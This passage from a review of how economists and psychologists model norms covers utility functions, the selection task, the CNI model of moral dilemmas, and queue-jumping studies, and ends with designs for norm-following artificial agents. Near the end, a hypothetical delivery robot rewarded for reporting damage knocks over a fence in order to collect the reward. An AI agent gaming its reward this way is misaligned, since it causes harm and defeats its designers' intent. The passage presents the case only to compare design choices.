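Only one person decides whether to keep or split the $10, so to make the choice symmetric, suppose both people choose in advance and a coin toss determines whose choice counts. If payoffs are in dollars, the Kantian term is 5 for both actions, since each person gets $5 if both would split and has an even chance of $10 if both would keep everything. Anyone with k below 1 therefore keeps the money. If payoffs are the square roots of the dollar amounts, the Kantian term is 2.24 for splitting and 1.58 for keeping, and anyone with k above 0.41 splits. So the model predicts sharing only with the added assumption that an extra dollar matters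 less to someone with more money.

### Utility over descriptions

*Language-based Games*, by Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, defines utility over descriptions of a game. A language is a set of statements about the game. A situation S is a consistent set of these statements to which no other can be added without contradiction, and the utility function u assigns it a number, u(S). A player can therefore prefer one state of the world to another only if the language can describe the difference.

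In one example, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. His utility is 1 if he proposes when she isn't expecting it or doesn't propose when she is, and 0 otherwise. The language used to define his utility must include statements about Alice's beliefs as well as Bob's actions. The language could also contain several descriptions of the same action. Someone who keeps the $10 might assign utility 7 to "I kept everything" but only 2 to "I gave a stranger nothing".

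Wording affects choices in experiments. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Capraro (2025), in *Human behaviour through a LENS*, describes an experiment in which more people turned down low offers when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Players also cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community game" than in one called the "Wall Street game". The name may have changed what players expected their partners to do, but such expectations can't explain the ultimatum game result, because the responder already knows the offer.

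### When a new option changes the norm

Now suppose the dictator and the stranger each already have the same amount of money, and the dictator gets a third option, to keep the $10 and take $1 from the stranger. The payoffs from keeping and splitting don't change. But keeping the $10 may look less bad when she could have taken more, so let N rise from −1 to 0 for keeping, with −1 for taking and 1 for splitting. The table leaves out the money they already had.

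| Model and menu | Keep | Split | Take $1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (β = 0.6), two options | 4 | 5 | – | Split |
| Inequity aversion (β = 0.6), three options | 4 | 5 | 3.8 | Split |
| Norm-dependent (γ = 3), two options | 7 | 8 | – | Split |
| Norm-dependent (γ = 3), three options | 10 | 8 | 8 | Keep |

With these values of N, everyone whose γ is between 2.5 and 5 switches from splitting to keeping. Fehr and Schmidt's function can't produce this switch for any β, because the utilities it gives to keeping and splitting don't depend on what else is on the menu. Alger and Weibull's function can't produce it either. A utility function over descriptions can, if the language of the descriptions includes statements about the options the person turned down.

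List found that dictators gave less when he let them take $1, which matches the norm-dependent prediction. Capraro and colleagues report that Krupka and Weber's participants also considered sharing nothing far less inappropriate when dictators could take money.

### Measuring appropriateness

If researchers chose N after seeing people's choices, a good fit would be worthless as evidence.

Suppose people can give any whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. The percentages of people who choose each of the eleven amounts add up to 100, so ten numbers describe the data. If N can take any value for each amount, a standard statistical model of choice also has ten adjustable numbers, because only the differences between the values matter. The model then fits any data perfectly but predicts nothing about a new game. A utility function over whole histories has much the same problem, as does a function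 that can give every description its own number.

Krupka and Weber avoid this by measuring N separately from behaviour. They describe a choice to people who won't make it themselves, and ask them to rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters earn money by matching the responses of others, so they have a reason to report what they think people agree on rather than their own opinion. Once the ratings fix N, the choices are needed only to estimate the weights on money and appropriateness.

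One comparison uses two dictator games with the same possible payoffs. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the "bully" game, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take. To end up with $6 and leave the other person $4, the dictator gives $4 in the standard game but takes $1 in the bully game. Raters judged such unequal results less appropriate when the dictator had to take money to reach them.

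Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, replicated this difference among 751 Americans with all five ways of measuring appropriateness that they tested. Paying for accuracy did not significantly change the ratings. Krupka and Weber's task produced the smallest gap between the games, and about half of its participants misunderstood it at first. Simply asking people how appropriate each action was produced the largest gap and best predicted the choices in Krupka and Weber's original data. Huffman and colleagues caution that these unpaid answers may be less reliable when a norm is controversial, because people may say what sounds good.

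Raters don't seem to skew their ratings in their own favour. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found similar ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game.

A shared norm can still differ from a person's own convictions. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan who can buy a steak for $5 or a vegan meal for $10. She may believe that most people approve of the steak, and buy the vegan meal anyway. Bašić and Verrina (2021) therefore use two norm terms:

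u(a) = v(π(a)) + γS(a) + δP(a)

S(a) is how appropriate others consider the action, and P(a) is how right the chooser considers it. Capraro cites a finding that personal norms explained behaviour better in anonymous games, while personal and social norms had similar influence when choices were public. Each additional term needs its own measurement, because otherwise its values can again be set freely to fit the choices.

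Descriptions are harder to measure. Capraro reports that a well-known tool for rating the emotional tone of words scored both "give" and "take" at 0, while people rated them 0.33 and −0.32. Scores from GPT-4 did help explain choices in the dictator game. His LENS model, in which language affects choices through emotions and norms, doesn't have a utility function yet.

### Predicting new choices

Krupka and Weber used their ratings to predict the choices of new participants and of those in earlier published experiments. They found that people would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately, and that this amount was fairly constant across experiments. If the $5 covers the whole step from N = −1 to N = 1, then γ is 2.5, the value at which a person is indifferent between keeping and splitting.

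The evidence on framing is less favourable. If taking is less appropriate than not giving, dictators should leave the other person more money in the bully game. Krupka and Weber found this, as did one earlier study, but Capraro and colleagues list four others that didn't. Huffman and colleagues' replication doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it repeated the ratings but not the choices. People reliably judge taking more harshly than not giving, but it is unclear how much this changes what they do. Reminders of norms have had mixed results too. Capraro cites studies in which they had no effect on honesty, and one in which they made people more self-serving.

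Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tested the other part of the formula, the weight each person puts on norms. Participants who waited longer at the traffic lights contributed more to a common fund, gave more in the dictator game, and demanded more before accepting an offer in the ultimatum game. They didn't make significantly higher offers themselves. This is a fairly demanding test, since waiting at a light has little to do with sharing money.

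Their later, regret-based theory leaves even less room for adjustment because the payoffs determine what counts as appropriate. It always rates an outcome that is better for everyone as more appropriate, so it can't explain why some people refuse to tell a lie that would benefit both players.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, combine Fehr and Schmidt's function with Alger and Weibull's to explain why people reject positive offers in the ultimatum game:

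u(a, b) = (1 − κ)π(a, b) − α max(π(b, a) − π(a, b), 0) − β max(π(a, b) − π(b, a), 0) + κπ(a, a)

The paper proves that a person rejects some positive offers if and only if α, their dislike of having less than the other person, is above zero. It calls this dislike spite because here it is equivalent to putting a negative weight on the other person's payoff. Moral concern, κ, can't cause rejections by itself, but it can amplify the effect of spite.

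Suppose a responder with α = 0.2 gets an offer of $2 out of $10, and would have offered $4 herself. If κ = 0, accepting is worth 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8, so she accepts. If κ = 0.5, her actual payoff counts for half as much, and accepting is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.2, so she rejects. The Kantian term doesn't count against rejecting, because two people who both offered $4 and rejected $2 would still reach a deal.

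Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) found that the combined model explained behaviour better than either part alone. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe fitted the model to the same data to see who rejects offers. They divided people into three types and predicted how each would play. In these predictions, two types reject some positive offers. One of them gives nothing in the dictator game and the other gives a substantial share, which is consistent with earlier evidence. But the predicted rejection thresholds are well below those in earlier studies, and Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat their predictions as mainly qualitative.

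The conclusion that spite drives rejections also depends on leaving appropriateness out of the model. The model would assign a positive α to a responder who rejects a low offer because she thinks it violates a norm. And because its terms depend only on payoffs, it can't explain why the wording of the option changes how often people reject.

### Whether a norm replaces the weighing

All these functions add the norm to a person's other considerations. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that legal norms work differently. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, explain his view and test whether it describes how people behave. Raz distinguished first-order reasons, which count for or against an action, from second-order reasons, which concern whether to act on first-order ones. He held that a legal norm gives people who accept the authority behind it an exclusionary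 reason, a second-order reason not to weigh the matter again themselves, because the authority has already weighed it. A driver who accepts a speed limit on a wet road doesn't need to estimate the risk of a crash, the time she would save by speeding or the chance of a fine.

Someone with a very high γ would obey the speed limit too, so compliance alone can't distinguish the two accounts. Hoeft and colleagues therefore examined whether a norm stops people from looking for information. In 2017 they recruited 784 Americans online as dictators in a version of Dana, Weber and Kuang's game, where people can avoid learning whether they are hurting the recipient. Option A paid the dictator 6 tokens and option B paid her 5, with each token worth 10 cents. One option paid the recipient 5 tokens and the other paid 1. Dictators could find out which was which, either for free or for a tenth of a token.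 Some dictators saw a request to choose A, others a request to choose B, and the rest no request. The instructions reminded them that they were free not to comply.

The last three rows of the table follow from the study's regression results, with some rounding.

| | No request | Request for A | Request for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the recipient's payoffs | 32% | 25% | 25% |
| Chose A without looking | 86% | 97% | 35% |
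| Chose A after learning that it hurt the recipient | 11% | 18% | 4% |
| Chose A after learning that it helped the recipient | 97% | 97% | 79% |

Both requests changed choices, and both reduced looking by the same amount. Hoeft and colleagues argue that this supports Raz, because people who weigh everything should still look when the norm asks them to make a sacrifice.

An additive model can also predict less looking, but looking should fall more when the request is for A than when it is for B. Suppose a dictator values a token for the recipient half as much as a token for herself, and following the request is worth c tokens to her. With no request, she would choose B if A hurt the recipient (7.5 for B against 6.5 for A) and A if it helped him (8.5 for A against 5.5 for B), so she has a reason to look. If the request is for A, the information stops mattering once c is above 1, because she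 would choose A in either case. If the request is for B, it stops mattering only once c is above 3.

The data are too imprecise to rule this out. With about 260 people in each group, the true rates of looking could easily differ by seven percentage points between the two requests, as large as the whole drop from 32% to 25%. Hoeft and colleagues put the statistical power of this comparison at only 52%. The drop is barely significant at the 5% level, and they didn't register their hypotheses in advance.

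Most people who looked then weighed the consequences. When they learned that A would hurt the recipient, 82% refused the request to choose it. But about a fifth of those who learned that B would leave both players worse off chose it when asked, compared with 3% without a request. People who look may be the least inclined to defer to authority, so these figures don't show how the others would have reacted to the same information.

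The requests also came from experimenters rather than a legislature. Hoeft and colleagues think this makes their test conservative, since real laws carry more authority. They acknowledge that people might instead be following a rule of thumb to save effort, which would be hard to distinguish from an exclusionary reason in this experiment.

Krupka and Weber's stable $5 figure is for participants as a group. A mixture of people who never reconsider a norm and people who ignore it could produce a similar figure, so it doesn't show that everyone weighs norms against money either.

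## How people reason about and judge rules

Psychologists have also studied how people reason about norms when they don't have to give anything up to follow them. In some studies participants look for violations of a rule, and in others they judge whether someone may break it.

### Looking for violations

In 1966 Peter Wason devised the selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 4 and 7. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. According to *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1985), fewer than 10% of college students typically get this right. Many choose A and 4.

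People do much better when the rule is a norm. If anyone drinking alcohol must be over eighteen, far more participants correctly check the person who is drinking and the person who is under eighteen. The logical form hasn't changed, so general skill in logic can't explain the improvement. Cheng and Holyoak proposed that people learn a set of four rules about permission from everyday life:

- Anyone who takes the action must satisfy the precondition.
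- Anyone who doesn't take the action need not satisfy the precondition.
- Anyone who satisfies the precondition may take the action.
- Anyone who doesn't satisfy the precondition must not take the action.

Only the first and last of these can be violated, and they pick out the drinker and the under-age person.

Cheng and Holyoak gave 88 students in Michigan and 82 in Hong Kong a rule that a sealed envelope must carry a 20-cent stamp. Hong Kong had enforced a similar rule until about six months earlier, while the Michigan students had no experience with one. Some students also read the reason for the rule, which was that sealed letters are usually personal and the post office wanted more revenue from them. The explanation improved the Michigan students' performance but made no significant difference in Hong Kong, where students already did well. Both groups did better on an unfamiliar rule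 about cholera vaccination when they were given the reason for it.

The explanation could have helped by showing which state of affairs was bad. A student who knows that the post office wants revenue might look for letters with too little postage without thinking about permission. Cheng and Holyoak therefore tried an abstract rule: "If one is to take action 'A,' then one must first satisfy precondition 'P.'" This problem was solved by 61% of the students who saw it first, while only 19% of those who started with a rule about letters and numbers solved theirs. Only 44 students took part, but the gap is large. The problem mentions no good or bad results, so the students had no states to rank, yet most of those who saw it first still found the possible violations.

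Leda Cosmides proposed a narrower mechanism, one that detects cheats in social exchange. A cheat takes a benefit without paying its cost. In one version of the selection task, Cosmides switched the two halves of the rule, so that the logically correct cards were no longer the ones that could expose a cheat. Participants still chose the cards that could, "benefit accepted" and "cost not paid". In *Can a General Deontic Logic Capture the Facts of Human Moral Reasoning?*, Cosmides and Tooby (2008) argue that moral concepts may reflect how natural selection shaped the mind.

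Cheat detection doesn't cover every norm that people reason about well. Sutherland (1999), in *The Role of Probability in Indicative and Deontic Conditionals*, describes a rule that Ken Manktelow and David Over tested in 1990, "If you clear up spilt blood, you must wear rubber gloves." Cleaning up blood is hardly a benefit, but participants had little difficulty choosing the right cards. Manktelow and Over thought that Cosmides was right to bring in costs and benefits but had defined them too narrowly, since people would prefer to be wearing gloves if they had to touch blood.

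### Whose violation to look for

Manktelow and Over developed this idea in 1991 with a mother's promise to her son: "If you tidy your room then you may go out to play." The mother presumably prefers a tidy room, and the son prefers to go out. She should therefore worry about him going out without tidying, while he should worry about her keeping him in after he tidies.

Participants saw four cards about different days, showing "tidied", "did not tidy", "went out" and "did not go out". Those who took the mother's side mostly chose "did not tidy" and "went out", as Manktelow and Over had predicted. Manktelow and Over expected those who took the son's side to choose "tidied" and "did not go out", but at first the most common response was to turn over all four cards. The mother's version of the story had included a third person who recorded what happened. When Manktelow and Over added such a person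 to the son's version, the predicted choice became the most common.

They then used a shop's offer of a free gift to customers who spent more than £100, and asked different participants to look for different breaches.

| Suspected breach | Most common choice of cards |
|---|---|
| The shop refuses a gift to a customer who qualifies | Spent over £100, took no gift |
| The shop gives a gift to a customer who doesn't qualify | Did not spend over £100, took a gift |
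| A customer qualifies but doesn't take the gift | Spent over £100, took no gift |
| A customer takes a gift without qualifying | Did not spend over £100, took a gift |

Manktelow and Over concluded that a theory of reasoning about norms has to include utilities and social roles. The mother-and-son experiment supports this better than the shop experiment, where participants knew which breach to look for and could have matched it to the cards without considering anyone's preferences. Like the car standing in the junction, the cards show the outcome but not how it came about, so they look the same whether the shop refused a gift or the customer didn't want one.

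Utilities explain most naturally why someone checks one card and ignores another. Suppose a mother gains 10 from catching her son when he went out without tidying, and loses 1 by turning over a card. If he hadn't tidied on 20% of the days he went out, checking a "went out" card has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. If she trusts him and puts the figure at 5%, the expected utility is −0.5 and she shouldn't check. Sutherland found a large effect of probability on reasoning about an immigration rule, which fits this kind of calculation. But the calculation presupposes that the mother already knows what counts as a violation. She learns that from the rule, and uses her utilities only to decide whether to look for one.

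Over, Manktelow and Hadjichristidis (2004) later proposed, in *Conditions for the acceptance of deontic conditionals*, that people find "if p then must q" acceptable to the extent that they prefer p with q to p without q. On this account, people accept the rule "if you clean up blood, you must wear gloves" because they prefer cleaning up blood with gloves to doing it without them. Some deontic logicians define conditional obligation by the same comparison. The abstract also reports evidence that people's acceptance of a permission depends partly on how they value the case in which someone takes the permitted action without meeting the condition. So people may judge whether to have a rule by comparing states, even if they detect violations by applying the rule.

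### Rights, relevance and rival explanations

Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne thought utilities were unnecessary. In their theory, people build mental models of the possibilities that a rule allows and forbids, and choose the cards that match the possibilities they have represented. On this view, the new version of the son's story worked because its instructions pointed to one serious violation. Manktelow and Over replied that "serious" can only mean serious for the son, so the explanation still depends on his utilities.

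Holyoak and Cheng (1995), in *Pragmatic Reasoning With a Point of View*, explain the same reversals in terms of rights and duties. They discuss a rule that Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug used, under which an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. An employee reads this as a duty of the employer, and checks people who worked at the weekend and people who got no day off. An employer reads it as a conditional permission, and checks people who took a day off and people who didn't work at the weekend. Holyoak and Cheng need to assume only that people attend to their own rights and to other people's duties.

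These explanations are hard to separate because rights usually protect something their holders want. A better test would use an employee who is entitled to a day off but would rather work. If she still checks for employers who withhold days off, her rights explain her choice better than her preferences do. In a 1995 response to commentators, Holyoak and Cheng accepted that expected utilities affect whether people check a potential violation, and that this goes beyond their original theory.

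The task may also measure how people understand sentences. In *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) proposed that participants infer consequences of the rule in the order they come to mind, stop when the rule seems relevant enough, and choose the cards that test those consequences. A prohibition on under-age drinking immediately brings under-age drinkers to mind. If this is right, the drinking problem is easy because of what makes the rule worth stating, and the reasoning need not be specific to norms. People also do better with some rules that aren't norms when the context is right, which supports such general accounts.

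Decades of further experiments haven't settled the matter. Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird analysed 228 of them. Their abstract, reproduced in *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018), describes an intuitive process that selects cards matching the rule and a deliberate one that selects potential counterexamples. They claimed to have eliminated all but one of 15 later theories. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reports that critics replied that the preferred model often fails to fit the data and is non-identifiable. This means that different parameter settings produce the same predictions, so no amount of data about choices can show which setting is correct.

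### What a trolley answer leaves open

An obvious violation can still be worth committing. Psychologists study this with dilemmas like Lazar's trolley cases. In the switch version, pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge version, saving the five requires pushing a man in front of the trolley. Researchers traditionally call a choice to act utilitarian and a refusal deontological.

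A participant's choice in the footbridge dilemma doesn't reliably show the reason for it. Someone who would push the man may care a lot about the five people, or very little about killing. Someone who refuses may object to killing, or may prefer not to act whatever the circumstances. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction, to separate these possibilities.

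Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, illustrate the design with a hospital director who is treating a student with a rare virus. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving the student a fatal drug. In the other two, the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which could spread the virus. A norm forbids the action in the first pair and requires it in the second. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and causes stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether the action does more good than harm.

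The model has three parameters between 0 and 1. C is the probability that a response follows the overall consequences. If it doesn't, N is the probability that it follows the norm. If it follows neither, I is the probability of doing nothing. The probabilities of choosing to act are then

Forbidden, more good than harm: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Forbidden, more harm than good: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

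Required, more good than harm: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Required, more harm than good: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

An ordinary trolley dilemma measures only the first of these numbers. The three invented groups below would look the same in such a study, because 64% of each would act.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, N, I | 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 | 0.1, 0, 0.4 |
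| Forbidden, more good than harm | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Forbidden, more harm than good | 24% | 54% | 54% |
| Required, more good than harm | 76% | 82% | 64% |
| Required, more harm than good | 36% | 72% | 54% |

The other three rows show that Group 1 responds most to consequences, Group 2 is the most inclined to act, and Group 3 ignores the norm. C is the rate of acting when the benefits are greater minus the rate when they are smaller. In Group 1, this is 64% − 24% = 0.4 under one kind of norm and 76% − 36% = 0.4 under the other. The model requires the two differences to be equal, so researchers can reject it if consequences matter much more under one kind of norm than under the other.

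### Estimates from the CNI model

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants. When people answered the dilemmas again a month later, their C and N scores were fairly stable, correlating with their first scores at 0.81 and 0.84. The correlation for I was only 0.41, so individual scores for inaction are much less reliable. The next table gives average correlations from the review. A positive number means the parameter was higher in the condition or group named on the left.

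| | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to do, compared with judging what is acceptable | 0.01 | −0.15 | 0.22 |
| More cognitive reflection | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| More psychopathic traits | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.16 |

In the CNI studies, people with more psychopathic traits were much less sensitive to norms than other people and slightly less sensitive to overall consequences. These results correct a common reading of trolley studies, that such people are utilitarians because they are more willing to sacrifice one person for five.

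Reflection had small effects on sensitivity to both consequences and norms, so the results don't support the idea that people follow norms by instinct and calculate consequences when they think. Results also varied between experiments. In one, time pressure reduced sensitivity to consequences, while in two others a distracting mental task increased inaction but didn't change sensitivity to consequences or norms. What people think about may matter more than how long they think. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski asked British participants either to consider reasons for their choice or to rely on intuition. Considering reasons made people more sensitive to norms, regardless of how long they took.

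The model may also help explain why people facing the trolley problem are usually more willing to pull the lever than to push the man off the footbridge. In a Polish sample of 702 people, sensitivity to consequences predicted answers to the switch dilemma better than answers to the footbridge dilemma, while sensitivity to norms predicted answers to the footbridge dilemma better.

### Norms in the model and norms in participants' heads

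In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) object to treating inaction as a separate factor. "First, do no harm" is a deontological principle, and anyone who applies it consistently will often refuse to act. They cite an earlier finding that many people oppose a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many people as the disease. A dislike of causing harm by acting may explain why these people reject the better outcome, but it is no reason to set their answers aside.

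Their other main objection is that the CNI model uses a single parameter, N, for norms that differ in strength. In one dilemma, a surgeon considers killing a patient for his organs. In another version, which reverses the norm, the surgeon considers stopping a colleague from doing so. Baron and Goodwin think the norm against killing is much stronger than the norm to prevent a killing.

If people obey prohibitions more often than requirements, the CNI model can indicate a preference for inaction that doesn't exist. Suppose people ignore overall consequences, 80% obey the norm against killing, and only 40% obey the norm that requires preventing it. Under each norm, the rest choose at random, so nobody has a general preference for inaction. Then 10% act when the norm forbids it and 70% act when the norm requires it. The CNI equations fit these figures exactly with C = 0, N = 0.6 and I = 0.75,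 which a researcher would report as a strong preference for inaction.

Participants may also not accept the story as written. They may think that a surgeon who overrules a colleague could damage trust in the hospital, or that the colleague may know something she doesn't. Someone who refuses to interfere for these reasons is thinking about consequences, but the model may count the refusal as a preference for inaction. Baron and Goodwin asked their own participants to judge the norms and consequences, and concluded that disagreement with the researchers' assumptions explains much of the original result. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues defended the model in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020). In their 2021 response, Baron and Goodwin accepted that it helps to separate two possible influences on answers to the usual dilemmas, but the dispute continued.

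The parameter N also doesn't distinguish following a norm from preferring the state that results. In the hospital stories, following the norm always means choosing the option in which the student survives. The director withholds the fatal drug in one pair of stories and sends the student home in the other. Someone with the utility function "1 if the student lives, 0 if she dies" would therefore get N = 1 without considering what is forbidden or required. Gawronski and Ng define the norms by the immediate effect of each action, and stress that the parameters describe patterns of responses, not mental processes. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* nevertheless describes the model as a sequence in which people consider consequences, then norms, and finally their preference for acting or not, although this order is only a feature of the equations.

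### Values attached to actions

Fiery Cushman proposed an account of the processes themselves in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013). He borrowed a distinction from reinforcement learning between model-based and model-free methods. A model-based learner predicts which states an action will lead to and calculates its expected utility. A model-free learner stores a value for the action itself and adjusts it after each experience:

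new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α is the speed of learning. Suppose a child pushes other children three times and each time gets a punishment worth −10. If α is 0.5, the value of pushing falls from 0 to −5, −7.5 and finally −8.75. If she then learns that a certain push will be harmless and go unpunished, a model-based calculation values it at 0 immediately. The stored value is still −8.75, so she is reluctant to push. Her preference is act-based, although she acquired it through outcomes.

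Cushman and colleagues had tested for such reluctance in *Simulating Murder* (2012). Participants carried out pretend harms, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer or firing a disabled handgun at the experimenter. Although they knew nobody would get hurt, their blood vessels constricted more, a sign of stress, than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements that didn't look harmful. In a 2014 study, Ryan Miller, Ivar Hannikainen and Cushman asked people how much they would mind actions that look violent but do no harm, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and how much they minded seeing people suffer. Dislike of the actions better predicted whether people condemned harm in moral dilemmas than dislike of seeing suffering did.

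This is good evidence that people can dislike an action apart from its results, but weaker evidence about where the dislike comes from. Most people have never pushed anyone off a bridge, so they can't have learned the value of doing so by trial and error, and Cushman's account has to assume that they generalise from ordinary pushing. They could also have absorbed a rule from their parents, or feel uneasy about how a violent gesture reflects on them. A stored dislike of a physical action like pushing is also little help with norms such as tax law, where the same movement of a pen can be legal or illegal.

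### "What if everyone did that?"

People sometimes condemn an action that is harmless on its own because it would be harmful if many people did it. Sydney Levine and colleagues studied this in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020). In their main scenario, people fish in a lake and a more effective hook becomes available. The fish can survive if a few people use the hook but not if many do. Participants judged whether one man may use it, and the researchers varied how many others would like to.

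His own fishing does no damage in any version, so someone who looked only at the actual results should always give the same answer. A fixed rule about hooks wouldn't distinguish the versions either. But participants found his action less acceptable when more people wanted to do the same. Levine and colleagues modelled this using the utility of the state that would follow if everyone interested felt free to act. They found that this model predicted adults' judgements in ways that alternative models couldn't, and that children showed a similar pattern.

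The calculation resembles Alger and Weibull's Kantian term, but it counts only people who want to do the thing. This avoids judging harmless choices wrong because of what would happen if literally everybody made them. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food, but few people want to be dentists, so letting them do so doesn't threaten the food supply.

Universalization is a way of judging by world states, although those states may never occur. The fishing results could also be explained in two other ways. If twenty people want the better hook and nineteen hold back, participants may think it unfair that the man who uses it takes advantage of the others. They may also doubt that the others will keep holding back once they see him, and so be judging by ordinary consequences, which the researchers tried to exclude.

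### Breaking a rule for the sake of its purpose

Queues are useful for studying exceptions because almost everyone knows the rule and has seen it broken for a good reason. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Edmond Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about jumping a queue at a delicatessen, a bathroom and airport security, and varied the person's reason for wanting to go ahead. They also asked people to judge the likely effects, such as how much the person would gain and others would lose, and used these judgements to model when an exception is acceptable.

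A queue of nine people shows why the effects matter. If each person takes three minutes, a newcomer has to wait 27 minutes. If she only needs a spoon, which takes ten seconds, letting her go first delays each of the others by ten seconds and saves her nearly half an hour. The queue still works even if everyone who needs a spoon does the same. If she wants a full meal and is just impatient, letting her in delays the others by three minutes each, and there would soon be no queue if every impatient person did it. In a 2023 study of queue-jumping, Joseph Kwon and colleagues argued that people combine the actual outcome with what would happen if everyone in that position did the same.

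People can also override a rule by imagining an agreement. In *When Rules Are Over-Ruled* (2024), Levine and colleagues argued that a rule may be overridden if the people it protects would have accepted a deal. They also argued that neither fixed rules nor total benefits could explain their participants' judgements. In the spoon example, all three approaches recommend letting her go first. To tell the approaches apart, researchers need cases in which the total benefit is large but the people in the queue would refuse.

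When people judge whether someone has broken a rule, they tend to rely more on its wording than on its purpose. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*, presented cases in which an action violated the letter of a rule without defeating its purpose, or the reverse. Their studies had 5,794 participants in total. In a survey across 15 countries, people generally gave more weight to the letter, though how much more varied by country. Legal experts favoured the letter even more than other people did. In a game where players had to give matching answers without communicating, the incentive to coordinate also pushed them towards the literal meaning.

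These findings are compatible with the queue studies. Someone can think that the customer with the spoon jumped the queue and that it was fine to do so. That person treats the rule as fixed when identifying the violation, and considers world states only when deciding whether to excuse it. A single acceptability rating would not separate these two steps. The models of queue-jumping could therefore predict verdicts very well without showing whether people calculate delays, remember similar exceptions or imagine what others in the queue would say.

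### From hypothetical cases to real ones

In the CNI studies, people were less sensitive to norms when they said what they would do than when they judged what was acceptable. Both kinds of answer were hypothetical. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues compared a hypothetical dilemma with one that participants believed to be real. Five mice were about to get an electric shock, and pressing a button would send it to a single mouse in another cage instead. No mouse was actually shocked.

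People were about twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone in the hypothetical version as in the apparently real one. Their answers to a set of standard dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how uncomfortable and doubtful they felt about the decision. Shocking a mouse is very different from killing a person, so the gap may be a different size in trolley dilemmas. The failure to predict behaviour is more worrying for models fitted to written dilemmas, because a model could reproduce everyone's answers exactly and still be wrong about who would press the button.

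## Artificial agents built to follow norms

Psychologists have to infer from people's answers how much weight they give a norm. The designer of an artificial agent chooses the weight herself, or chooses a design that has no weights. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route across a private garden, which is worth 12 but violates a norm, or a compliant route worth 5. She could build the norm into the robot in four ways:

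- Penalty: the robot loses P for each violation.
- Utility for compliance: the robot gains b for each applicable norm it follows.
- Filter: the robot discards every forbidden action, then picks the best of the rest.
- Strict priority: the robot keeps only the actions with the fewest violations, then picks the best of those.

With a penalty P, the short route is worth 12 − P, so the robot takes it whenever P is below 7. With a utility b for compliance, the compliant route is worth 5 + b, which exceeds 12 only if b is above 7, so the break-even point is the same. The two designs differ when the robot can affect which norms apply. Suppose it must report any damage it causes. If each report adds 10 to its utility and knocking over a fence subtracts 3, the robot gains 7 by knocking over a fence and reporting it. A penalty for failing to report gives it no reason to knock over the fence.

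A filter and strict priority both send the robot along the compliant route, however much the short one is worth. They differ when every available action violates a norm. Suppose roadworks close the compliant route. The robot can cross the garden, with one violation, or take a detour worth 30, with two violations. Standing still is worth nothing and also violates a norm, because the robot is blocking a fire exit.

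| Situation | Penalty of 10 | Filter | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route worth 12, compliant route worth 5 | Compliant route | Compliant route | Compliant route |
| Short route worth 1,000, compliant route worth 5 | Short route | Compliant route | Compliant route |
| Compliant route closed | Detour | No action left | Short route |

### When the filter removes everything

*Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018) describes a filter for systems of several agents. The idea comes from economic models in which norms restrict the choices that a consumer's utility function would otherwise determine. Each agent ranks the possible states and picks the permissible act that leads to the state it ranks highest. Permissibility also depends on states, since an act is impermissible if it leads to a state with some feature that the norms forbid the agent to bring about.

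One example is a team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot is at the center of a protected area of nine squares and can move one square north, south, east or west. Under one norm, if two robots' areas don't overlap, neither robot may make a move that creates an overlap of two or three squares.

Suppose a robot has four others around it, one three squares away in each direction. Its area doesn't overlap with any of theirs, but a step in any direction would create an overlap of three squares, so the norm forbids all four moves. By Odelstad and Boman's formula, the robot then has no actions to choose from.

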